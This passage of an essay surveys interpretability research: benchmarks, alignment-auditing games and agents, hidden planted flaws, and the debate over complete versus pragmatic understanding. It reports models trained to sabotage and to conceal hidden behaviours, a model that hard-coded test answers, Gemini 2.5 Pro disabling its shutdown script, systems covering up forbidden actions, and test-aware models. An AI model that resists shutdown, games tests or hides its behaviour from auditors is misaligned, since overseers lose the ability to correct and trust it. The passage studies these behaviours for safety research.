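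The design row has few examples. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, gives one of the better ones. Researchers knew from work on induction heads how transformers copy from earlier text, and that state-space models, an older family of designs, lacked such a mechanism. This knowledge influenced the design of Mamba, a newer state-space model.

### Comparing methods on explanation

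Researchers used to test each new method on their own tasks with their own scores, so it was hard to tell whether the methods were improving. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods on four tasks, including arithmetic and the sentences about Mary and John.

One half of the benchmark tests methods for finding circuits. With each method, the team builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model's connections to all of them, and measures what share of the model's preference for the right answer each circuit reproduces. The score is the average distance of that share from 1, so 0 is best, and random circuits score about 0.7.

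The best method overall was a form of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate all at once the effect of patching each connection. On the Mary and John sentences it scored 0.03 in GPT-2 small and 0.02 in a small Qwen model (lower is better). Actually patching each connection should be more accurate, but it scored 0.02 in GPT-2 and 0.49 in Qwen. The Qwen result may be worse because exact patching is so slow that the team ran it on fewer examples. Exact patching also tests connections one at a time, so it can miss what happens when several change together. A method that relied only on similarity between what one part writes and another reads did about as badly as random circuits on three of the four models, as one would expect if explanation requires causal evidence.

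The other half tests whether a method can find where a model represents a particular intermediate step. Suppose the model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one. If researchers replace that carry with the zero carried in 30 + 47, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The most successful method, distributed alignment search, trains a set of directions to make such swaps work. When Llama 3.1 answered multiple-choice science questions, the step was finding the position of the right option. Averaged over layers, the swaps had the predicted effect 74 percent of the time with trained directions, 69 percent with a selection of the raw numbers in the activations, and 55 percent with a selection of sparse autoencoder latents.

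All of these methods scored only 31 to 33 percent on the carry in Gemma 2. The model may not carry a one at all, since Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers in a quite different way. Distributed alignment search needs a hypothesis about the steps in advance, so it suits researchers testing an explanation better than those without one.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports later entries to the benchmark. Combining several methods improved the circuits, and non-linear methods were substantially better at locating intermediate steps. The second result needs the same caution as results from a powerful probe, because a more flexible method can compute more of an intermediate step itself instead of finding it in the model.

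### Searching for a hidden flaw

The model organism that recommended chocolate for soup was built for an auditing game. Sam Marks and colleagues asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what was wrong with it. The three teams that could inspect the model's weights and search its training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists sparse autoencoders as one of several techniques in the game, where looking at which latents were active helped teams identify the objective. But the game can't show how much the autoencoders added, because the successful teams also had the training data.

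A team cannot repeat an auditing game once it knows the answer, so researchers now often use AI agents as auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent holding hundreds of conversations in parallel found 7 of 10 behaviours the company had implanted in test models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues had a person work with such an agent. Together they identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The test was fairly easy because the sabotaging models had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

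*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made the task harder by using 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle loyalty to Russia, and further training not to admit to it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right, which is lenient because the other nine could be wrong without penalty.

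The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58 percent without using the model's internals. It had a second language model write many opening passages for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that used the model's internals raised success on the easiest group of models from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average, but slightly lowered it on the models trained most effectively against confession. Steering the models towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3 percent, partly because steered models admitted to faults they did not have and the agent followed these false leads.

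A tool can provide the right clue without helping the agent that uses it, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. On a model that cheated at programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers, the autoencoder pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. An autoencoder was more useful in another case, where it helped the agent find a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. However, the agent found the bias in 15 runs with each of two of the tools that only use prompts.

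The best auditing tools may just be better ways of getting a model to explain itself. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this possibility with 720 small models, each trained to follow a hidden rule for a decision such as whether to buy a car. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave no explanation and some described a false rule. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

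When the explanations were truthful, an agent that read them predicted 81.8 percent of decisions correctly, and no internal tool did better. The best internal tool raised accuracy from 75 percent to 79.7 percent when models gave no explanation, and to 78.7 percent when they gave false ones. That tool estimates how much each part of the input affected the decision, so it resembles the older attribution methods. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that the scores from the successful tools depended mainly on whether an attribute mattered to the decision. The logit lens scores depended mostly on the attribute itself, so a car's colour could score highly whether or not it affected the decision.

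### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

All of these audits used flaws that researchers had planted. Short training on one narrow behaviour can leave obvious traces in a model's activations, even on unrelated text. Tools that find these traces might miss a flaw that developed gradually during ordinary training.

Szablewski and colleagues tested this by planting the same harmless quirks in small models in seven ways. One quirk was to mention submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. The team matched how often each version showed its quirk, yet the tools found it far more easily in some versions than in others. The most realistic method, mixing the quirk into the data for one of the model's normal training stages, often made it harder to find. Quirks were generally much harder still to find in models that had learned them by imitating a different model that already had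 them. Success on a single model organism is therefore weak evidence that a tool will work on a commercial model.

Unrealistic training can also make tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the models from *Pando* with a method that damaged their general abilities less. The logit lens improved most on the models whose abilities recovered most. The team then planted demographic biases in a model that answers medical questions, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. Among 163 such models, those with a race bias were easiest to audit and those with an age bias were hardest. Internal tools helped with race, but honesty steering made the auditor worse at finding the age bias. Models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning were much easier to audit without any internal tools.

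Karvonen and colleagues had an agent look for odd behaviour in models' answers to real users' prompts, rather than planting flaws. The agent then edited the prompts to find the cause, as with the random numbers. A second agent saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. The researchers then gave it one of three tools that had done well in earlier audits: sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders, or activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. None of the three improved its predictions.

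The team's explanation is convincing. A planted secret stands out because the activations contain something that appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, and the agent needs to find out whether it had an effect. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but the natural language autoencoder's explicitly connected them for only 0.6 percent of the edits that mattered.

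This is evidence against such tools, but it doesn't settle the matter. The agent could read activations but not change them, which ruled out patching and steering. Every behaviour in the test also had a cause that someone could find by editing the prompt, and internal tools are least needed in such cases. Prompt edits are less conclusive when the suspected cause is that the model recognises a test without saying so, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

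Karvonen and colleagues also re-examined published cases where natural language autoencoders had helped explain a model's behaviour, including the answers in Russian and the rigged calculator. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Guesses still have to be checked, but researchers might have reached the same answer with less work if they had asked for guesses first.

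### A medical assistant that agrees too readily

In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses an AI assistant that suggests diagnoses. On 1,000 test cases, the assistant is right 90 percent of the time when the user offers no opinion, but only 60 percent of the time when the user proposes a wrong diagnosis.

An auditor who did not suspect that a model defers to users who are wrong could miss it. This was one of the behaviours in *AuditBench*, and the auditing agent found it in only 17 of 64 runs by ordinary conversation, but in 41 when it had summaries of long test conversations conducted by another program.

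The hospital could detect the fault in use by training a probe on cases where a wrong suggestion changed a right answer. The harmless examples must include many cases where the assistant agreed with a correct suggestion, or the probe will learn to detect agreement. The baseline is to ask the assistant again without the user's opinion and see whether its answer changes, which requires a second run. Suppose 300 of 10,000 conversations contain a harmful agreement. A probe that catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would raise 240 real alarms and 97 false ones. That would be a success if staff can review 337 conversations and the probe works as well on departments whose notes were not in the training data.

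The fault might occur because the assistant works out the right diagnosis and then defers to the user, or because the user's suggestion changes how it interprets the symptoms. To compare these hypotheses, researchers can start by moving the suggestion to the end of the prompt. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so the activations at the symptoms then can't depend on the suggestion. If the assistant still makes just as many mistakes, the fault doesn't require a distorted first reading of the symptoms.

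They could then find a direction for deference using questions about history or geography, and ablate it in the medical cases. If the assistant had been deferring, the right diagnoses should return. The explanation succeeds if this happens on new cases and ablating random directions has no such effect. A probe that finds the right diagnosis in the activations would be weaker evidence for the same hypothesis.

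To reduce the fault, the hospital should first instruct the assistant to form its own view before considering the user's, since prompting beat every form of steering in Wu and colleagues' benchmark. The next step would be to train the assistant further on conversations in which it politely corrects the user. Steering is worth trying if both fall short. Success might mean that accuracy when users make wrong suggestions rises from 60 to 85 percent, while the assistant still accepts correct suggestions as often as before. Without the second condition, an assistant could pass by contradicting everyone. The hospital should also check the assistant's tone, since steering Claude away from sycophancy made it harsher.

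To predict the fault in the next model, the developer has to make a numerical forecast before training ends, for example that wrong suggestions will lower accuracy by 20 to 25 points. It could base the forecast on how often the new training data reward agreement, and on whether a vector for flattery becomes more active from one checkpoint to the next. The simplest baseline is to assume the next model will have the same 30-point drop as this one. Internal measures are useful only if they improve on that baseline across several models, because one good result could be luck.

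### Rules for choosing

Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends trying simple methods first and using complicated ones only if the simple ones fail. The comparisons above support this, since the simple method often performed better. When it did not, it served as a baseline for measuring how much the complicated one improved the results.

Orgad and colleagues want researchers to judge their work by whether it is actionable, meaning that it informs a decision about something other than interpretability itself. They object to "grading on a curve", or comparing interpretability methods only with one another. They want researchers to test a new steering method against a good prompt and a small amount of fine-tuning as well, and to check that it works on other models and leaves unrelated abilities intact. They also ask researchers to name the people who could act on a result, because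 a clinician needs reasons in terms of symptoms and test results, while a developer may want to know which training examples caused a fault.

Access to the model can limit the choice of method, whatever the aim. Most interpretability methods need the model's weights and activations. A hospital that rents its assistant from an AI company can edit prompts and compare answers, but only the company can train a probe or patch an activation.

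Orgad and colleagues call a result "actionable" only if it supports a decision that people would not have made without it. In the medical example, if the hospital plans to retrain the assistant on corrected conversations whatever the cause of the fault, even an accurate explanation would change nothing. An explanation would be worth seeking if the two hypotheses called for different remedies. The assistant would need training in disagreeing if it computes the right diagnosis but defers, and training in diagnosing patients when someone has already suggested the wrong answer if it misreads the symptoms.

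## Should the field aim for complete understanding or useful partial results?

Some researchers want the field to aim for an understanding complete enough to guarantee, for example, that a model will never deceive anyone, whatever the input. A company might want that guarantee before letting a model run its computer systems. Other researchers would rather have partial results that help with problems people can already test. For instance, a hospital choosing how to retrain its AI assistant needs to understand only one fault.

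### Listing everything a model represents

*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives the best-known account of the goal of complete understanding. Olah wants to be able to make claims such as "a model will never lie". Such a claim must hold in the worst case, over more possible inputs than anyone can test, whereas machine learning normally measures average performance on inputs like the training data. Olah suggests that researchers could instead examine a complete, finite set of features. If a model had 1,000 features that were each either present or absent, there would be about 10³⁰¹ possible combinations but only 1,000 features to examine. Researchers would still have to work out what the features do together.

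Olah starts with small parts instead of the concepts people worry about because claims about small circuits are easier to verify, almost like mathematics. Searching for a concept directly can mislead researchers. For example, a layer of an image model might have detectors for dogs' snouts, fur and eyes, but none for a whole head. A probe trained on that layer can still predict very accurately whether the picture contains a dog's head, so a researcher may wrongly conclude that the layer already detects heads. Olah compares claims about small circuits to the foundations of mathematics, which mathematicians rarely use directly but can fall back on to check a result.

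A large model may have too many features for anyone to read. Olah hopes they come in families, like the neurons in one language model that each responded to a particular token in a particular language. Researchers could then describe many neurons with one table of tokens and languages. He accepts that AI systems may have to do much of the reading, but worries about relying on AI to audit AI. He calls the plan highly speculative and says it has a significant chance of failing.

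Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse models, restated the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). He thinks this understanding matters most when researchers can't use a model's behaviour to distinguish between rival explanations, for instance when the model might be scheming. He sees the small circuits in sparse models as evidence of progress.

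The strategy of checking every feature depends on features completely describing what a network does. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that weaker versions of this assumption are probably true and the strong version is probably false. It adds that few researchers may hold the strong version outright, although the strategy seems to require it.

### Why ruling something out is harder than finding it

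Suppose a model has ten dangerous mechanisms, and a method has a 60 percent chance of detecting each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding at least one is 99.99 percent, so auditors will almost certainly learn that something is wrong. But the chance of finding all ten is only 0.6 percent. For a 90 percent chance of finding all ten, the method would need a 99 percent chance of detecting each one.

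Finding nothing is also only weakly reassuring. Suppose auditors think there is a 10 percent chance that a model contains one dangerous mechanism. If they search with the same method and find nothing, that chance falls only to about 4 percent. A method that detects 90 percent of such mechanisms would lower it to about 1 percent.

Actual coverage may be far lower. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. Coverage would then be 3 percent at best, and a search that found nothing would lower the auditors' estimate only from 10 to 9.7 percent. Even these figures hold only if a dangerous mechanism is as easy to find as any other, but it is probably active less often than the concept of a London borough. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Olah's warning that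 a large part of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

The asymmetry also matters when developers claim to have removed knowledge from a model. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and individual neurons helped them see how it was hidden. They could conclude this without understanding the whole model, but proving that the knowledge was gone would have required knowing every place it could be stored.

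### Amodei's target and the state of the tools

Amodei's target for 2027, to "reliably detect most model problems", requires much more than an occasional discovery but doesn't require ruling anything out.

By the end of 2026, Anthropic's tools could do parts of the job. Natural language autoencoders had helped Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audit Claude Opus 4.6. But the best tool in *AuditBench* succeeded in 58 percent of runs, which may count as "most" but is hardly reliable. That tool did not use the models' internals, so its success owes little to interpretability.

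Tools are harder to score on real models than on model organisms because nobody knows how many problems a real model has, or therefore what share of them a tool has found. On the current evidence, Anthropic had not met the target by December 2026 and would need much faster progress to meet it during 2027. Amodei's bet on a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years is still undecided.

### The pragmatic alternative

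Neel Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind set out the case against aiming for complete understanding in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. They had been disappointed by progress towards complete reverse engineering, including their own, and much of their explanation concerns the models themselves. They cite superposition, particularly across layers, self-repair, and the reconstruction error of dictionaries, which in their view shows no sign of going away. Models now also produce long outputs, use tools and react to the results, and this behaviour is much harder to explain than a single next token. They also see no sign that weight-sparse models will become cheap enough to replace the most capable models.

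The team proposes that researchers start from a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help the arrival of very capable AI go well. Researchers usually can't test this goal directly because it concerns future models, so they choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models. For example, if the North Star is to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems, the proxy task might be to extract a known hidden goal from a model organism. A proxy task is good if success at it would convince researchers that they had moved closer to the North Star.

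Researchers in one project wanted to control what a model learns when developers can't remove a misleading cue from its training data. In their proxy task, every training example contained such a cue, and they had to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. After several ideas failed, they succeeded by ablating the directions for unwanted concepts during training. This method can also prevent emergent misalignment.

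The team contrasts such projects with its 2024 work on sparse autoencoders, when it mostly measured how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations with a given number of active latents. Reconstruction improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for the autoencoders to be useful. The team says it learned far more from tests on practical tasks, such as detecting harmful prompts.

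One experiment illustrates the team's advice to try simple methods first. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in a computing environment and learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its chain of thought and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added to the prompt that allowing the shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied, so they saw no need to examine its activations. This worked partly because the model's confusion was obvious from what it wrote, which researchers can't always count on.

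The team considers ambitious research one bet among several and doesn't want it to stop, but argues that the next researcher to enter the field would probably do more good working on proxy tasks on modern models. It also wants people to judge ambitious work by its results on these tasks.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how researchers more widely gave up hope that a single technique would explain everything. Anthropic, where much of the ambitious programme developed, has also changed its approach.

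### Anthropic's change of priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that his team had historically focused mainly on understanding neural networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. Over the previous year, the team had shifted substantially towards work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its applied work now concentrates on detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

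Lindsey's main reason is that safety work already needs interpretability. Developers have to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it as it happens and anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment. He expects these tasks to become harder to do by reading what models write, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Several AI systems have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. After such incidents, investigators want to know how the model interpreted the situation and which parts of the situation influenced its decisions, which Lindsey considers natural questions for interpretability.

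The team is continuing some basic research on model cognition and on generalisation, which is how the effects of training carry over to new situations. It is also starting projects to describe a model's cognition at different levels of abstraction.

Olah also expected much of the exciting work to happen at higher levels, but he wanted a foundation of well-understood circuits first. Lindsey's team is going ahead without that foundation, so it needs other ways to avoid mistakes like the one about dog heads. One way is to confirm each finding with a different method, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do, though this is a weaker safeguard than a complete account of the circuit would be.

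### Would better planning prevent discoveries?

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objects that the kind of planning Nanda's team recommends steers people away from deep discoveries. Olah similarly argued in 2023 that in a field without an established theory, researchers would learn more by following their curiosity and taste than by reasoning backwards from safety goals.

Defenders of the pragmatic approach reply that most progress is incremental, so a field shouldn't be organised around rare breakthroughs. Nanda's team also recommends following curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then testing a prediction that doesn't depend on interpretability concepts, such as "adding this vector will increase blackmail" rather than "this latent represents test awareness".

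The field's history doesn't settle the argument. The work on clock arithmetic produced an unusually clear explanation without solving a practical problem, but nobody has counted the similar projects that failed. Lindsey's earlier work gives Ngo some support. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, researchers began steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 after wondering what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. In another project, researchers spent a month or two asking what a chatbot's "assistant" character is before they found a direction that might make models harder to jailbreak. Nanda's team replies that Lindsey's group has excellent judgement and early access to new models, so it is more likely than most to find something by exploring.

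A related objection is that benchmarks crowd out understanding, because researchers who compete for a score may stop asking why a method works. The pragmatists answer that a proxy task can test understanding, since researchers must understand something about the model to extract a hidden goal or find the smallest change to a prompt that stops a deception. The team accepts that people can still optimise for the wrong thing. For example, a lie detector that only recognises explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score very well on a benchmark but miss every strategic lie.

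The Sonnet 4.5 case illustrates the danger, even though *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk by Nanda, presents it as an inspiration for the new approach. Several steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but did not lead it to blackmail anyone. Researchers who checked only for such mentions would have counted all of these vectors as successes. If they had instead searched for the vector that produced the most blackmail, they might have created the behaviour they were trying to reveal. Vectors that passed the same check gave different results, which is a further reason to doubt that steering revealed the model's true rate of misbehaviour.

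### Training one system to explain another

Jacob Steinhardt, co-founder of the research organisation Transluce, proposes training systems end to end to explain models, so that the explanations improve with more data and computing power. This approach differs from both manual reverse engineering and a collection of simple tools. Transluce's *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes one version. An encoder turns a model's activations into a short list of active concepts, and a decoder uses only that list to answer questions about what the model will do. Training rewards correct answers, so the two parts learn to pass on whatever information helps predict the model's behaviour.

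An explainer trained to answer questions about a model has an advantage over ordinary dictionaries, which learn to reconstruct activations whether or not the result helps anyone predict anything. It also gives researchers who want complete understanding a way to scale up without people reading billions of features. However, the explainer can only learn from questions whose answers its developers can check. They can check whether a model will refuse a request, but not whether it has a plan it has never acted on. The explainer may also answer correctly by recognising the topic of the prompt, without identifying the step that causes the behaviour. Researchers should therefore compare it with a system that reads only the prompt, and test it on cases where the same prompt could lead to different behaviour.

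Olah's worry about trust also applies when the explainer is itself a large network, because researchers need a reason to believe its answers on cases they can't check.

### Doubts about the whole enterprise

Some critics think interpretability deserves much less effort, whichever aim researchers pursue. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie examined the proposed ways for interpretability to make AI safer and found nearly all of them weak. He argued that using interpretability to audit models for deception was out of reach, and that other safety work deserved more attention.

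In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that years of research have had little practical benefit, and that large networks are probably too complex to explain briefly enough for a person to understand. They would rather study a network from the top down, through the broad patterns of activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

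Chris Potts defended interpretability against sceptics in 2025, though he acknowledged that people noticed and fixed GPT-4o's flattery without it. That example supports the sceptics, but users could see the fault. Methods that don't examine a model's internals are less dependable when the model behaves well because it recognises a test, or when a harmful act has two possible explanations that call for different fixes.

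Hendrycks and Hiscott's criticism is strongest against the ambitious aim. The methods they prefer resemble the probes and steering vectors that pragmatic researchers already use, so they disagree with those researchers less than their title suggests. Segerie raises a broader challenge by asking whether the same people could do more good elsewhere. For audits, the evidence supports his doubts fairly well, since tools that use only prompts have often matched or beaten tools that read activations. Probes are a good counterexample because they now filter dangerous requests in commercial systems using a small fraction of the compute a separate classifier needs.

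### Disagreements about facts and disagreements about values

Several of these disputes depend on facts that nobody has established yet, such as how messy networks are. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main job, complete coverage would take much less work than the pragmatists assume. thezvi quotes his view that deception is probably made up of smaller parts, with differences that matter for safety and that researchers will find only by looking. One observer noted that much of the excitement about his essay came from OpenAI staff outside interpretability, while specialists, including Leo Gao, were calmer. Cammarata also thinks that each explained neuron makes its neighbours easier to explain. Researchers could test this by measuring whether the work per neuron falls as they explain more of a model.

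People also disagree about how much time remains. In 2025, Amodei thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, well before his "MRI for AI". He hoped that even a one- or two-year lead over China would give the research time to mature. Companies' delays have so far been much shorter. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. Amodei called this substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

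Short timelines favour quick results, but the pragmatic case does not depend on short timelines. Nanda's team says it would want frequent tests against reality even if very capable AI were 20 years away, because it thinks research with good feedback makes faster progress. This is also a factual claim, and it is the one Ngo disputes.

Other differences would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Olah thinks the structure inside networks is beautiful and would be worth studying even if AI posed less danger. He also admits to an aesthetic dislike of explanations that only a machine can follow, and compares them to the computer proof of the four colour theorem about maps, which no person can check by hand. Nanda's team cares mainly about whether AI turns out well, so it has less reason to spend effort on beauty.

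People also differ in their willingness to gamble. Suppose complete understanding has a 5 percent chance of arriving in time and would then prevent 80 percent of disasters, while partial methods would certainly prevent 4 percent. Each prevents 4 percent on average. Someone who wants dependable improvements will prefer the partial methods, while someone who thinks a world with only slightly fewer disasters is still unacceptable may prefer the gamble. Most of the argument, though, is about the factual question of what these three percentages are.

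The best choice for a new researcher also depends on what others are doing. Nanda's team recommended pragmatic work in 2025, when it thought too few people were doing it. Anthropic's team has since moved in the same direction, so the case for adding one more pragmatic researcher is now weaker, even for someone who accepts the rest of the argument.
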